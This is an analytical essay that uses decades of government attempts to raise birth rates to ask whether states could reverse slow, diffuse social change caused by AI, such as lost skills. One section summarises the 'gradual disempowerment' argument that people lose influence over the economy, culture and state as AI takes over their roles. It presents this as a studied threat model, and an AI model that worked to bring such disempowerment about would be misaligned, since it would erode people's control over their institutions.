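# What Pronatalist Policy Teaches About Reversing Slow Social Change Caused by AI

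## What is being compared, and why start with birth rates?

Pronatalist policy is any public measure meant to raise the number of births, such as cash payments to parents, paid leave, subsidised childcare, help with housing, publicity campaigns and sometimes restrictions on abortion. Governments in Europe and East Asia have pursued such policies for decades, and birth rates there have mostly stayed low. That record is relevant to ministers who may soon have to ask whether the state can bring people back to a skill or activity they have slowly given up because AI does it for them. An education minister might ask this about students who no longer write an argument unaided, and a labour minister about firms that no longer train beginners.

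Falling birth rates and slow social change caused by AI are both diffuse changes, meaning that they result from many small private choices rather than a single decision or actor. A later parliament can restore a repealed law, but nobody ever decided that a country should have fewer children. People met partners later, stopped at one child, or never found a partner, each for reasons that made sense to them. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Patrick Norrick looked for a common cause by fitting a model to data from 236 countries since 1950. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), reports that the worldwide component of the fall peaked in 1978. Since then, separate national trends have driven the decline, with 219 pointing downwards and none levelling off. They argue that the usual explanations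 do not fit this pattern, and conjecture that modern life itself makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. A government facing such a change has no culprit to fine and no decision to overturn. The same difficulty arises when students let chatbots draft their essays, because each choice has almost no immediate effect and any harm comes from millions of them combined.

### Reversing, slowing and adapting

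"Bringing people back" can mean reversing a change, slowing it or adapting to it, and much confusion about birth policy comes from failing to distinguish these meanings. Reversal returns a behaviour to its earlier level. Slowing means the change continues in the same direction at a lower speed. Adapting accepts the change and rearranges pensions, schools or workplaces so that it does less damage.

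For births, reversal would mean a return to about 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. UN DESA's *World Fertility 2024* (2025) calls such a return within 30 years very unlikely for countries where fertility is now very low. Slowing the decline looks more attainable. In *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* (Scientific American, August 2025), Fernández-Villaverde argues that a gain of even 0.2 or 0.3 children per woman would give countries time to prepare. For example, a population whose women have 1.7 children each halves in a little over three generations, but at 1.9 children each, halving takes about seven.

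Adaptation covers later retirement, immigration and a larger care workforce. UN News (2026) reports growing interest in "demographic resilience", which means anticipating population change and adjusting institutions to it. Adaptation is also difficult. Plans to raise the retirement age led to street protests in Russia in 2018 and in France in 2023.

The same distinction applies to AI. Reversal would mean that students again write unaided as often and as well as they once did. Slowing the loss would mean keeping more of them practising for longer. Adapting might mean letting most people lose the skill while making sure that a few keep it in case AI systems fail. A policy that completely fails to reverse the loss can still delay it enough to be worth the cost, so each policy has to be judged against a stated aim.

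### Why births make a useful test

Reversing a diffuse change is hard to study because governments rarely make a serious attempt at it. Falling birth rates are an exception. Governments noticed the fall, tracked it year by year, said they wanted to reverse it, and spent heavily trying. *Family policy from a global perspective* tabulates 195 government reports to the UN, of which 43 describe fertility as too low and list policies to raise it. UN DESA found that half of the 82 countries and areas with a long history of low fertility and usable data had such policies by 2019.

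Some of these states were strong. The political scientist Patricia Thornton doubts that any modern state has intervened in reproduction as extensively as China, yet calls its recent turn towards encouraging births "visibly ineffective". RAND, an American research institute, likewise finds that China's measures have not mitigated the decline.

Births also look like a favourable case for the state, since it was encouraging something many citizens said they wanted. A review of 168 surveys from 37 European countries, summarised by UN DESA, found that most people still thought two children ideal, even where they were having far fewer. A government that wants people to do without a convenient machine may not have that advantage. But the desire for children can also weaken. Japanese women surveyed in 2016 wanted 2.0 children on average, compared with 1.8 in 2021.

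Another reason to start with birth rates is that births are easy to count, and most rich countries have counted them well for a long time. No comparable data exist for people's ability to write an argument or their habit of attending public meetings, so either could decline a good deal before a government noticed.

### How demographers count births

Most headlines about birth rates use the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a hypothetical woman would have over her life if the birth rates of a single calendar year applied to her at every age. Demographers calculate it by adding up that year's birth rates for women of each age from 15 to 49. If one woman in ten gives birth at each age from 25 to 39, and nobody does at any other age, the total fertility rate is fifteen times 0.1, or 1.5.

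Completed fertility is the average number of children that a generation of women has had by the end of its childbearing years. This is the figure that matters in the long run, as Fernández-Villaverde explains in an interview with Derek Thompson (*The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*), but it takes decades to know. It can differ widely from the total fertility rate when people change the age at which they have children. In Czechia the total fertility rate fell from 1.9 in 1970 to nearly 1.1 in 1999, then recovered to about 1.8 in 2021. Completed fertility changed much more smoothly, and UN DESA expects women born in 1984 to end up with nearly 1.7 children each. Much of the fall and recovery was a timing effect, meaning a change in yearly births caused by people having children earlier or later rather than having more or fewer.

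A bonus that persuades couples to have next year's baby this year raises the total fertility rate, so the policy can look successful even if completed fertility has not changed.

Replacement level is 2.1 births per woman rather than 2.0 because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they reach childbearing age. Experts disagree on whether the global rate has already fallen below it. UN DESA estimates a rate of 2.2 in 2024 and expects it to reach 2.1 in 2050, whereas Fernández-Villaverde thinks it probably fell below replacement in 2023. Part of the dispute is over poor data from sub-Saharan Africa. The UN's revisions give some support to the earlier date, since in 2013 it projected a rate of 2.4 for 2024.

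Population momentum is the tendency of a population to keep growing or shrinking for decades after its birth rate changes, because the sizes of the generations already alive are fixed. Suppose three generations of women are alive, with 900 in each and 2,700 in total. At replacement level, each woman has 2.1 children on average, which supplies one future mother. If one generation has only 1.4 children each, its 900 women leave 600 daughters who become mothers, and the total falls to 2,400 as the oldest generation dies. Even if policy brings those 600 daughters straight back to 2.1 children each, they only replace themselves, and the total falls again to 2,100 when the next generation of 900 dies.

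| Stage | Grandmothers | Mothers | Daughters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 900 | 900 | 900 | 2,700 |
| One generation has 1.4 children each | 900 | 900 | 600 | 2,400 |
| The rate returns to 2.1 | 900 | 600 | 600 | 2,100 |
| The rate stays at 2.1 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |

Two of the three drops come after the birth rate has fully recovered, and the population settles a third smaller than it began. To get the old numbers back, the 600 women would need more than three children each. The UN projects a similar effect in China, where it expects yearly births to fall from 8.8 million in 2024 to 6.1 million in 2054 even though it assumes the fertility rate will rise a little.

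Momentum also hides the start of a decline. A couple with one child has not replaced itself, but if all four grandparents are alive, the family has still grown for now. The problem is therefore hard to see when it would be easiest to act on, and the benefits of a successful policy appear long after the minister responsible has left office. That skills have a similar momentum is an inference, but a plausible one, because each generation of experts trains the next.

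### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors give the most developed argument for concern when people hand over tasks to machines that do them well. They circulated it in January 2025 and published a conference version later that year. Their hypothesis, which they call gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over their roles in each. This could happen without a sudden leap in capability, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

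The argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to achieve growth.

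AI then removes the need for people, first in the economy. Duvenaud accepts in principle the standard economic argument that people will always find work at some wage, because there is always more to do and trade benefits both sides. He doubts it in practice because hiring a person has costs beyond the wage. Firms do not employ twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. Once machines are faster and more reliable, adult workers may also seem more trouble than they are worth, and a hospital that insists on a human surgeon may seem reckless. Competition would push employers toward machines even if every employer were fond of people.

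Citizens without jobs would depend on payments from the state and have strong reason to campaign for bigger ones. Duvenaud expects this to make politics unstable and give governments a motive to keep citizens out of power. The argument about culture is the hardest to state precisely. In the past, groups with ruinous customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours, which kept culture roughly in line with human needs. Duvenaud thinks this check has already weakened, and that machines which produce culture and talk to one another could move culture further from what is good for people.

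*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the losses reinforce one another. In its account, wealth influences both the stories people hear and the choices governments make, and cultural change then affects how people behave in markets and politics. Eventually the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because people would need influence to get it back. The paper treats that outcome as an existential catastrophe. Critics dispute several steps in this argument.

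Nobody can yet test the whole chain of argument, which rests on reasoning about incentives. One part of it does have a historical parallel. Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that well-behaved AIs would warn people in time, but he worries that a society can see a bad outcome coming and still fail to coordinate against it. The fall in births is a long, well-documented case of a society that had ample warning.

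Demography also has a version of the irreversible step, called a tipping point, beyond which a change feeds itself and removing its original cause no longer undoes it. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes how this might happen with births. As families with children become rarer, new homes could get smaller, and restaurants and public transport could become less accommodating, making it even harder to have a child. Brookings presents this as a possibility that some models predict, not as an established fact.

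### The inference

Put together, the record and the argument suggest a conclusion about AI policy. It runs:

1. Strong governments with money, good data and a firm wish to restore births have failed to restore them.
2. The loss of skills and participation to AI resembles the fall in births in the features that made births hard to restore.
3. So governments should expect to fail if they try to reverse that loss.

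The first premise is a reported finding if "restore" is read strictly. The research reviews that UN DESA cites found that pronatalist policy had "positive but limited" effects on childbearing, but it has not lastingly returned any of these countries to its earlier birth rate. The second premise is an analogy, and the argument depends mostly on it. We can't judge it without knowing why birth rates were so hard to raise, because two changes may both be diffuse and still differ in whatever caused that difficulty. Even if both premises hold, the third line is only an expectation, and only about reversal. It leaves open whether governments could slow the loss, adapt to it, or prevent it before habits become fixed.

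Few authors have argued this explicitly, although several have come close. Fernández-Villaverde has told an audience that only fertility and deep learning matter now. The economist Scott Sumner discusses both subjects in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*. Sumner doubts that China's one-child policy had much effect on births and is sceptical of the present campaign to raise them, but then turns to forecasting without asking whether a state that cannot steer births could steer the use of AI. Sumner's main point is that AI may change society so much that no present trend, including fertility, remains a guide, which would undermine any confident inference.

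The work closest to this inference is by the economist Robin Hanson, whose worry about cultural drift Duvenaud mentions with approval. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson sees two ways to respond to low fertility: join a coalition of elites prestigious enough to change world culture, or join an insular subculture that still has many children. He thinks neither is at all likely to work.

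## What have governments tried, and what happened to births?

The number of countries with policies to raise the birth rate grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015, according to *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024). Weil, an economist at Brown University, thinks these policies have generally not worked.

A birth rate can rise after a policy for other reasons. Couples may rush to marry once a pandemic is over, or women who put off children in their twenties may have them in their thirties. In 1945 the demographer Frank Notestein warned that fertility in rich countries would have to rise a good deal to stop their populations shrinking, and he expected governments to find this very hard to bring about. Births then boomed for almost two decades, both in France, which had generous family allowances, and in the United States, which had nothing comparable. A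 government that introduced a baby bonus in 1945 could have credited it with a rise that would have happened anyway.

The table gives each country's total fertility rate near the start of its main effort, at its highest point since then, and more recently. China's figures are UN estimates.

| Country | Main measures | Near the start | High point since | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Tax relief, housing grants and forgivable loans, from 2010 | 1.25 (2010) | 1.61 (2021) | 1.27 (first half of 2026) |
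| Poland | Monthly payment per child, from 2016 | 1.3 (2015) | 1.45 (2017) | 1.1 (2024) |
| Russia | Maternity capital, from 2007 | 1.3 (2006) | 1.8 (2015) | 1.4 (2024) |
| France | Allowances, tax relief and childcare, since the 1930s | 1.7 (1993) | 2.0 (2010) | 1.56 (2025) |
| Sweden | Paid parental leave since 1974, public childcare | 1.5 (1999) | 2.0 (2010) | 1.4 (2024) |
| Germany | Earnings-related leave from 2007, nursery places | 1.3 (2006) | 1.6 (2016) | 1.35 (2024) |
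| Czechia | Long paid leave, child tax credits | 1.1 (1999) | 1.8 (2021) | 1.4 (2024) |
| Singapore | Baby bonus, from 2001 | 1.4 (2001) | No lasting rise | 0.87 (2025) |
| Japan | Repeated programmes since 1990 | 1.57 (1989) | 1.45 (2015) | 1.15 (2024) |
| South Korea | Five-year plans, from 2006 | 1.1 (2006) | 1.3 (2012) | 0.9 (third quarter of 2026) |
| China | Birth limits eased from 2016, payments from 2025 | 1.7 (2015) | 1.8 (2017) | 1.0 (2024) |

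The first figure for France and Sweden, whose systems are much older, is the low point before the last rise. Japan's 1.45 was a partial recovery from 1.26 in 2005.

Public spending on families does not explain much of the difference in fertility between countries. The news site Asia Times compared the mostly rich countries of the OECD and found only a loose tendency for fertility to be higher where governments spent more. In 2019 France, the Scandinavian countries and Hungary spent about 3 per cent of GDP on family subsidies and had higher fertility than Italy, South Korea, Japan and Spain, which spent around 1.5 per cent. Poland was an exception, with high spending and few births. Birth rates in France, Sweden and Hungary have since dropped well below their 2019 levels.

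### Hungary: the boldest attempt in Europe

Viktor Orbán's governments, in office from 2010 to 2026, made births a national cause and refused to use immigration as a substitute. They gave parents income tax relief that grew with each child. In 2015 they introduced housing grants that also grew with each child, and in 2019 they added an interest-free loan for married couples who promised to have a baby. In 2020 they exempted mothers of four from income tax for life, and they later extended the exemption to mothers of three and began phasing it in for mothers of two. *Hungary's Fertility Outcomes Highlight Pro-Natal Policy Limitations*, from AEI, a conservative American think tank, puts spending on family subsidies at around 5 per cent of GDP, well above the 2019 figure, probably because it counts more kinds of support. Unlike most governments, Hungary's also set a target of returning to 2.1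 children per woman by 2030.

Hungary's fertility rate rose from 1.23 in 2011 to 1.61 in 2021, according to OSW (2025), a Polish state research institute that studies central and eastern Europe. The Institute for Family Studies' *Is Hungary Experiencing a Policy-Induced Baby Boom?*, written while the rate was still climbing, concluded that the gains were "probably at least partly" the result of policy.

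Fertility also rose in nearby countries over the same ten years. Czechia, which ran no comparable campaign, went from 1.43 to 1.83 births per woman, a slightly larger gain than Hungary's, and rates rose in Slovakia and Romania too. Hungary started from a lower level, so it may have needed its subsidies to keep up, but its rise can't be credited to the government's loans without further evidence.

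Hungary's gain in fertility then disappeared. *Hungary's fertility rate returns to pre-Orban levels despite record family spending*, a Hvylya report on a Cato Institute study by the Swedish writer Johan Norberg, gives a rate of 1.39 for 2024 and an estimated 1.31 for 2025. Ancsy (2026), in *KSH*, reports the Hungarian statistics office's figures of 1.27 for the first half of 2026 and 1.28 a year earlier. Births fell by 2 per cent over that year, but births per thousand women of childbearing age rose very slightly, so most of the drop came from there being fewer such women, an effect called population momentum. Haász (2026), in *Sokkolóan kevés gyerek született augusztusban*, reported that births in August were 7.4 per cent lower than a year before. September was the first month on record with fewer than 200 births a day.

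By 2024 Czechia's fertility rate had fallen about 0.46 from its peak, and Hungary's only about half as much. Someone who credits Hungary's subsidies could fairly point to that gap as evidence that they slowed the fall for a while, a more modest success than the government had promised.

János Tóth, a philosopher at the University of Szeged who studies demography, thinks the incentives worked especially well for the lower middle class in the countryside, according to Pension Policy International's *What one country's experiment says about attempts to boost birth rates*. The same sum bought less in the cities, where fertility is lowest. Inflation then reduced the value of the loan.

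### What happens to couples who took the money and had no child

The baby loan tied public money to an actual birth more closely than any other part of the Hungarian programme. A couple could borrow up to 10 million forints (about £25,000), later 11 million, and spend it on anything. The loan stayed interest-free if they had a child within five years. After a second child, the state cancelled 30 per cent of the remaining debt, and after a third it cancelled the rest. If the couple had no child in that time, they had to repay the interest the state had covered, and the remaining debt became an ordinary commercial loan.

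At the end of 2025, 267,000 couples held such a loan and 77,000 of them had not yet met the condition, according to *Magyarok tízezrei ülnek egy több milliós időzített bombán* (2026), from the financial news site Portfolio. Some still had years left, but the earliest borrowers, from 2019 to 2021, were close to their deadline even after a two-year extension. Bonta (2026), in *Babára várva, hitelcsapdában*, counted 24,700 couples without the promised child, nearly a fifth of the early loans, who together owed 182 billion forints. Most faced a bill of 1.5 to 3.7 million forints (roughly €4,000 to €10,000) payable within 120 days. Their monthly repayments, until then capped at 51,000 forints, could rise to about 100,000. Portfolio estimated a smaller rise for a typical couple, from 45,000 to 81,000.

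Péter Magyar's government, which replaced Orbán's in 2026, inherited the problem. It first moved the deadline from July to November. It then issued a decree that lets couples pay in instalments and removes the punitive interest from new contracts, according to Portfolio's *Megérkezett a mentőöv a babaváró hiteleseknek* (2026). For existing contracts, the decree only makes a non-binding request that banks be lenient. Pénzcentrum's *Itt a rendelet Babavárósok mentőövéről* (2026) reports that poorer couples can have up to a million forints of debt written off.

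Portfolio had warned in June that most of the ways out would reward people for not keeping their side of the bargain. Bonta thinks that most of the childless borrowers acted in good faith but that a fair number treated the loan as free money. The state could not easily tell the two groups apart. A condition like this only works as an incentive if the state is willing to enforce it, and here enforcement would have meant sending large bills to couples who had tried for a child and failed. Molnár (2026) reported in *Kármán András* that the new government's main housing loan, launched in October 2026, has no condition about children or marriage.

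Four-fifths of the early borrowers had a child in time, but many of them were newly married and would have had a child in the next five years anyway. Economists call money paid to such people deadweight, and measuring it takes a different kind of study than counting births.

### Cash payments in Poland and Russia

Poland's policy was much simpler. From April 2016 the state paid 500 zlotys a month for every second and later child, and for the first child in poorer families. In July 2019 it extended the payment to all children. The fertility rate rose from about 1.3 in 2015 to 1.45 in 2017, but began to fall before the 2019 extension and reached 1.1 in 2024. By 2023 inflation had reduced the payment's value by about a third. An increase to 800 zlotys in January 2024 roughly restored that value but had no visible effect on births.

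The payment cut child poverty, which was one of its purposes, so the programme was not a complete failure. But it had at most a brief effect on births, and the short rise in 2016 and 2017 looks like couples having a second child earlier than they otherwise would have.

Russia introduced maternity capital in 2007. A family that had a second or later child received a certificate worth 250,000 roubles, about $10,000 at the time, which it could spend on housing, the child's education or the mother's pension. In 2020 the government extended the scheme to first children. Fertility rose from 1.3 births per woman in 2006 to nearly 1.8 in 2015, then fell to about 1.4.

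This is one of the larger increases that followed any single measure, but there are reasons to be careful about attributing it to maternity capital. The rate had been recovering since 1999, when it stood below 1.2 after the economic collapse of the nineties, and incomes were growing fast when maternity capital was introduced. The rate later fell while the certificate was still in place, although the war in Ukraine has made Russian birth figures hard to interpret since 2022. The government does not seem to think money is enough. Weil notes that in 2024 it banned "child-free propaganda", one of the campaigns and restrictions that several states have turned to.

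### France and the Nordic countries

If generous, lasting support were enough to keep births up, it should have done so in France and the Nordic countries. Weil traces French anxiety about births to 1890–1892, when deaths exceeded births in peacetime, and by 1910 the sociologist Robert Hertz was complaining that the newspapers wrote about little else. The French state built up family allowances in the 1930s and later added tax relief that grows with family size, along with nearly universal nursery school from age three. Sweden introduced paid leave for both parents in 1974, and the other Nordic countries also combined long leave with subsidised childcare.

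For years, France and the Nordic countries were the standard proof that family policy works. In 2010, France and Sweden both had about two children per woman, and Finland and Denmark were not far behind. By 2025 the French rate was 1.56, and deaths in France exceeded births for the first time since the end of the Second World War. By 2024 Sweden's rate had dropped to 1.4. Finland's had dropped to about 1.25, below that of Germany, which for decades had been the example of what happens without Nordic policies.

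None of these governments dismantled its system. France trimmed benefits for better-off families between 2012 and 2015, and Finland reduced child benefit by about 8 per cent in 2015 and restricted the right to full-time day care in 2016. These cuts may have contributed a little to the fall in births, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the support remained in place and Finnish fertility had been falling since 2010.

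The policies may still keep the birth rate higher than it would otherwise be, even as it falls for other reasons. Spain, which spends about half as much as France, had a fertility rate of 1.16 in 2022, and the French rate has been well above that throughout. Looking only at the French trend would miss such an effect, while looking only at the gap between France and Spain would probably exaggerate it, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

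### Partial recoveries in Germany and Czechia

Germany is perhaps the best evidence from a large country that policy can raise births. Its fertility rate had stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 since the mid-nineties. In 2007 the government replaced a low flat payment with a parental allowance modelled on Sweden's. The allowance covered about two-thirds of a parent's previous net pay, up to €1,800 a month, for 12 months, or 14 if the other parent also took leave. From August 2013 every child had a legal right to a nursery place from its first birthday. The fertility rate reached 1.6 in 2016.

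Some of this came from immigration, since foreign women in Germany had far more children on average than German citizens, whose own rate peaked at around 1.5. Completed fertility is better evidence than the yearly rate, because changes in the timing of births cannot explain a rise in it. German women born in 1968, who reached the end of their childbearing years without the reforms, had 1.49 children on average, the lowest of any generation. Women born in the mid-seventies had nearly 1.6, a small but real increase. They were already in their early thirties when the new allowance started, so it can have influenced only part of their childbearing.

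The yearly rate has since fallen back to 1.35, close to where it was before the reforms, although the allowance and the nursery places remain. It will not be clear until the 2040s whether today's younger German women will also finish with fewer children or are only having them later.

Czechia's recovery was larger, but much of it came from women having children they had postponed after the end of communism. Czech parents could draw an allowance for up to four years, and child tax credits are fairly generous, so family policy may have made it easier to have those children. But these policies did not prevent the fertility rate from falling by a quarter between 2021 and 2024. Most of that drop came before the government shortened the allowance to three years for children born from January 2024.

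Births rose across central Europe in the 2010s and fell after 2021, in countries with very different policies. A country that introduced its programme around 2010 would almost certainly have seen births rise afterwards, even if the programme had no effect.

### Singapore and Japan: decades of programmes

Singapore's government is wealthy and has a reputation for getting things done. It introduced its baby bonus in 2001, when the fertility rate was 1.4, and over the years added matched savings accounts, leave for parents, and priority in public housing. In 2025 the rate fell to 0.87 and births dropped below 30,000 for the first time since independence (Ang 2026, *Singapore has overhauled its baby bonus scheme*, Fortune).

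In August 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a replacement, with more childcare leave, cheaper care and extra chances to get subsidised housing. It is worth close to S$70,000 (about US$55,000) per child by the age of 17, or about S$4,000 a year. Bussarawan Teerawichitchainan, a demographer at the National University of Singapore, thinks it is better designed than earlier support, which varied with birth order, was spread across separate schemes and paid much of the money around the birth. The new package ties support to each child and pays it over most of childhood. But Teerawichitchainan also acknowledges that fertility kept falling for many years as support grew, and says parents now complain about time and work pressures as much as money.

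Tan Poh Lin, another researcher at the university, states a more limited aim, saying that higher fertility is needed to slow the change and let society adjust. The package could succeed by this standard even if Singapore's fertility never comes near replacement level again. Meanwhile the country adapts by importing labour, and foreign workers already make up about 40 per cent of its workforce.

Japan has been trying for longer. In 1966, the year of the Fire Horse in the traditional calendar, births fell by a quarter because of a superstition that girls born that year would bring misfortune to their husbands. The fertility rate dropped to 1.58, then recovered. In 1989 it fell to 1.57 without any such superstition, and the "1.57 shock" led to what Weil describes as repeated rounds of initiatives, new laws and administrative changes. Weil says these may have had some impact, but by 2019 the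 rate was 1.36.

Japan's latest round of measures is its most expensive. A strategy adopted in December 2023 added about 3.6 trillion yen a year, some 0.6 per cent of GDP, for child allowances without an income limit, higher leave pay and more childcare. The first results looked poor. Births to Japanese nationals fell to 671,236 in 2025, another record low. In 2023 the national population institute had projected that births would fall below 680,000 by 2040, fifteen years later than they did.

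Births in Japan rose in the first half of 2026, the first increase for that half of the year in 11 years. Births to Japanese nationals rose 0.4 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026). Including foreign residents, the increase was 0.8 per cent, or 2,788 babies. Because 2026 is a Fire Horse year, the first since 1966, the old superstition against having children in such years appears to have lost most of its hold.

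Experts quoted in CNA's *Japan is spending billions to encourage people to have babies* (2026) say it is too early to credit the government, and the marriage figures support their caution. Nearly all births in Japan are to married couples, and marriages recovered in 2024 and 2025. The promise of better support may have contributed to that recovery, but weddings delayed by the pandemic would also have produced it. Xinhua's *Japan's births in H1 rise for first time in 11 years* (2026) reports that marriages rose by only 418 couples in the first half of 2026, so the number of couples marrying may already have stopped growing.

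The rise was also very uneven. Births in Tokyo rose by nearly 5 per cent, according to CNA's *Japan records first rise in births in 11 years* (2026). That is almost 2,000 more babies, around two-thirds or more of the national increase. Tokyo's city government is rich, pays child benefits on top of the national ones, and made nurseries free for first children in 2025, which would fit a policy effect. But the city also draws young adults from the rest of the country, and if they marry there, their children are born in Tokyo instead of elsewhere. If a national policy worked, births should rise in Osaka and Hokkaido as well.

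### South Korea's rebound

South Korea began its five-year plans to address low fertility in 2006, when the rate was 1.1 children per woman. Officials have put total spending up to 2021 at 280 trillion won, about $200 billion, but this includes a good deal of general housing support. Spending on family benefits alone was around 1.5 per cent of GDP in 2019, which is low for a rich country. The fertility rate edged up to 1.3 in 2012, then fell nearly every year to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest of any country. Parents now receive far more than they did in 2006. Since 2024 the state has paid a million won a month, around $700, for a child in its first year, and offered cheap mortgages to families with newborns.

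Births in South Korea have risen year on year in every month since July 2024. In the first nine months of 2026 they rose 14.3 per cent, the fastest growth since records began in 1981, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The fertility rate for the third quarter was 0.9. No other country in the table has seen a recent rise as large, and anyone who expects pronatalist policy always to fail should take it seriously.

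The statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages over the past two years, a larger population in their thirties, and more positive attitudes towards having children. The second cause can be checked against the fertility rate, which does not depend on how many women there are. Births rose by 12.2 per cent in September, and Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that the total fertility rate for that month went from 0.85 to 0.95, an increase of about 12 per cent. So nearly all of the rise comes from women being more likely to have a child at a given age, and very little from the larger generation.

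Delayed marriages may also explain part of the rise. Koreans postponed many weddings from 2020 to 2022, and almost all births there follow a marriage. Some of the babies born in 2025 and 2026 would then be late rather than additional, and the birth rate would fall again once these couples finished having children. The start of the rise is hard to attribute to the larger payments, because babies born in July 2024 were conceived in autumn 2023, before those payments took effect. The payments may have influenced later births.

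Marriages in South Korea, which lead births by a year or two, fell by 11.7 per cent in September 2026, the second monthly fall in a row. Two months are too few to establish a trend. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, in *少子化見曙光！韓國前九月新生兒增14.3%史上最快* (2026), links the September fall to the autumn holiday, which came earlier than in 2025, and to a delay connected with a subsidy for newlyweds. If couples are putting off registering their marriage until they qualify for the subsidy, it is shifting the timing of marriages, much as a baby bonus can shift the timing of births.

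The recovery may not last, and so far it has only brought the country's fertility rate back to roughly its 2019 level of 0.92, which the government regarded as an emergency. At a rate of 0.95, each generation of women would have fewer than half the daughters needed to replace it. Deaths exceeded births by 4,705 in September alone.

### China after the one-child policy

China went from restricting births to paying for them within a decade. The government formally ended the one-child policy in January 2016 by allowing every couple two children, and it raised the limit to three in 2021. Births rose from 16.6 million in 2015 to 17.9 million in 2016, then fell almost every year to 9 million in 2023. Many couples who had been waiting for permission quickly had a second child, but there were fewer such couples than officials had hoped. According to Weil, Chinese fertility had been below replacement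 since 1992, so by 2016 the legal limit was no longer the main reason families were small.

China's central government pays 3,600 yuan a year, about $500, for each child under three, under a policy announced in July 2025 and backdated to January. Local governments add their own bonuses, some of them much larger. Births had risen slightly in 2024, to 9.5 million on the official count, helped by weddings delayed during the pandemic and by the belief that the Year of the Dragon is a lucky one for children. In 2025 they fell to 7.9 million, the lowest since the founding of the People's Republic. The national payment could not have done much to prevent this, since most babies born in 2025 were conceived before it was announced. A one-fifth fall in marriages in 2024 was probably a larger influence.

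### Israel, where births never fell as far

Israel has had close to three children per woman for most of the past three decades, and had about 2.9 in 2024, which makes it the only rich country well above replacement. The state pays for in vitro fertilisation until a woman has two children, with an age limit of 45, on terms that hardly any other country offers. However, its spending on family benefits is not especially high for a rich country.

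Religion explains a large part of the difference, since ultra-Orthodox women have more than six children on average. But secular Jewish women have about two, more than women in France or Sweden, so religion cannot be the whole explanation. Between the mid-1990s and the late 2010s, Jewish fertility in Israel rose from about 2.6 to 3.1 children per woman, while incomes and women's education also rose. Over a similar period, the rate among Muslim citizens fell from more than four to about three, although both groups live under the same family policy.

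## How many extra births does public money buy?

To judge a baby bonus, a government needs to know how many births there would have been without it, and nobody can observe that. Comparing countries does not help much. Oster's *Should We Pay People to Have Babies?* compares the United States with Canada, Norway and Sweden. The United States gives parents the least help of the four and had the highest fertility in 2022, but few people would conclude from this that withholding help raises the birth rate.

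Economists look instead for people whom a policy left out for reasons unrelated to how much they want children. They may compare families who qualify for a payment with similar families who do not. If births rise by 5 per cent in the first group and fall by 3 per cent in the second, they credit the policy with a gain of about 8 per cent. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if births in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Economists may also compare births just before and just after a cut-off date, since little else should change within a few weeks. Where local governments introduce a payment in different years, they can compare places that have started it with places that have not yet done so.

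### Quebec's bonus for third children

In May 1988 Quebec introduced a payment for newborns. By 1992 it was worth C$500 for a first child, C$1,000 for a second and C$8,000, spread over five years, for a third or later child. The province cancelled it in 1997, and the minister for families called it a "lamentable failure". The raw numbers seemed to support her, because about 85,000 babies were born in Quebec in both 1988 and 1996.

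But the number of women in their twenties had fallen by a fifth in the meantime. *Quebec's Baby Bonus* (Milligan 2002) compared the province with the rest of Canada, where fertility was higher by 0.29 children per woman in 1989 but by only 0.04 in 1996. Assuming Quebec would otherwise have followed the national trend, Milligan estimated that the bonus produced about 93,000 extra births over eight years, an increase of 14.5 per cent.

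Something other than the bonus may have raised births in Quebec, where politicians had been worrying publicly about the province's future. Milligan compared third births with first births, because a general change of mood should affect both, while the bonus heavily favoured the third. Between 1987 and 1993 the rate of third and later births rose by 35 per cent in Quebec and fell by 3 per cent elsewhere, which is strong evidence that the money mattered. First births also rose faster in Quebec than elsewhere, by 15 per cent against 7. The C$500 payment for a first birth is unlikely to explain that, so part of the 14.5 per cent may have had other causes. Milligan thinks the figure is, if anything, too low, because controlling for family and economic circumstances made the estimated effect larger.

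### Cut-off dates in Spain and Russia

Spain offers an unusual test because the government both introduced and withdrew a benefit without warning. On 3 July 2007 the prime minister announced a payment of €2,500 for every child born from the start of that month. On 12 May 2010, in the middle of an economic crisis, he announced that it would end on 31 December.

González and Trommlerová (2023), in *Cash Transfers and Fertility*, used these dates to estimate how people responded. Women who learned of the benefit while pregnant could not have conceived because of it, so the early rise in births, 0.9 per cent, had to come from fewer abortions. Babies conceived after the announcement began to arrive in April 2008 and added another 1.7 per cent, for a total of about 3 per cent. When the government announced the end of the benefit, births rose by 4 per cent for the last three months of 2010, again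 because some women who were already pregnant decided against an abortion. About 2,000 families also seem to have scheduled an early delivery in late December to meet the deadline. After the benefit ended, births fell by about 6 per cent.

Ending the payment seems to have had twice the effect of introducing it, but the two changes happened in very different economies. The fall in births was four times as large in the provinces the crisis hit hardest. The €2,500 may have mattered more to people who were losing their jobs than it had to people in the boom of 2007. Spain also made abortion available on request in 2010, which makes that year harder to interpret.

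Russia's maternity capital was a much larger payment, worth about 18 months of average wages. Sorvachev and Yakovlev (2020), in *Could a child subsidy increase long-run fertility and stability of families?*, found that monthly births jumped in July 2007, nine months after the government publicised the scheme, and put the immediate effect at about 10 per cent. A gradual recovery from the nineties would not produce a jump in a single month, so the jump is better evidence of the payment's effect than the rise in the yearly rate.

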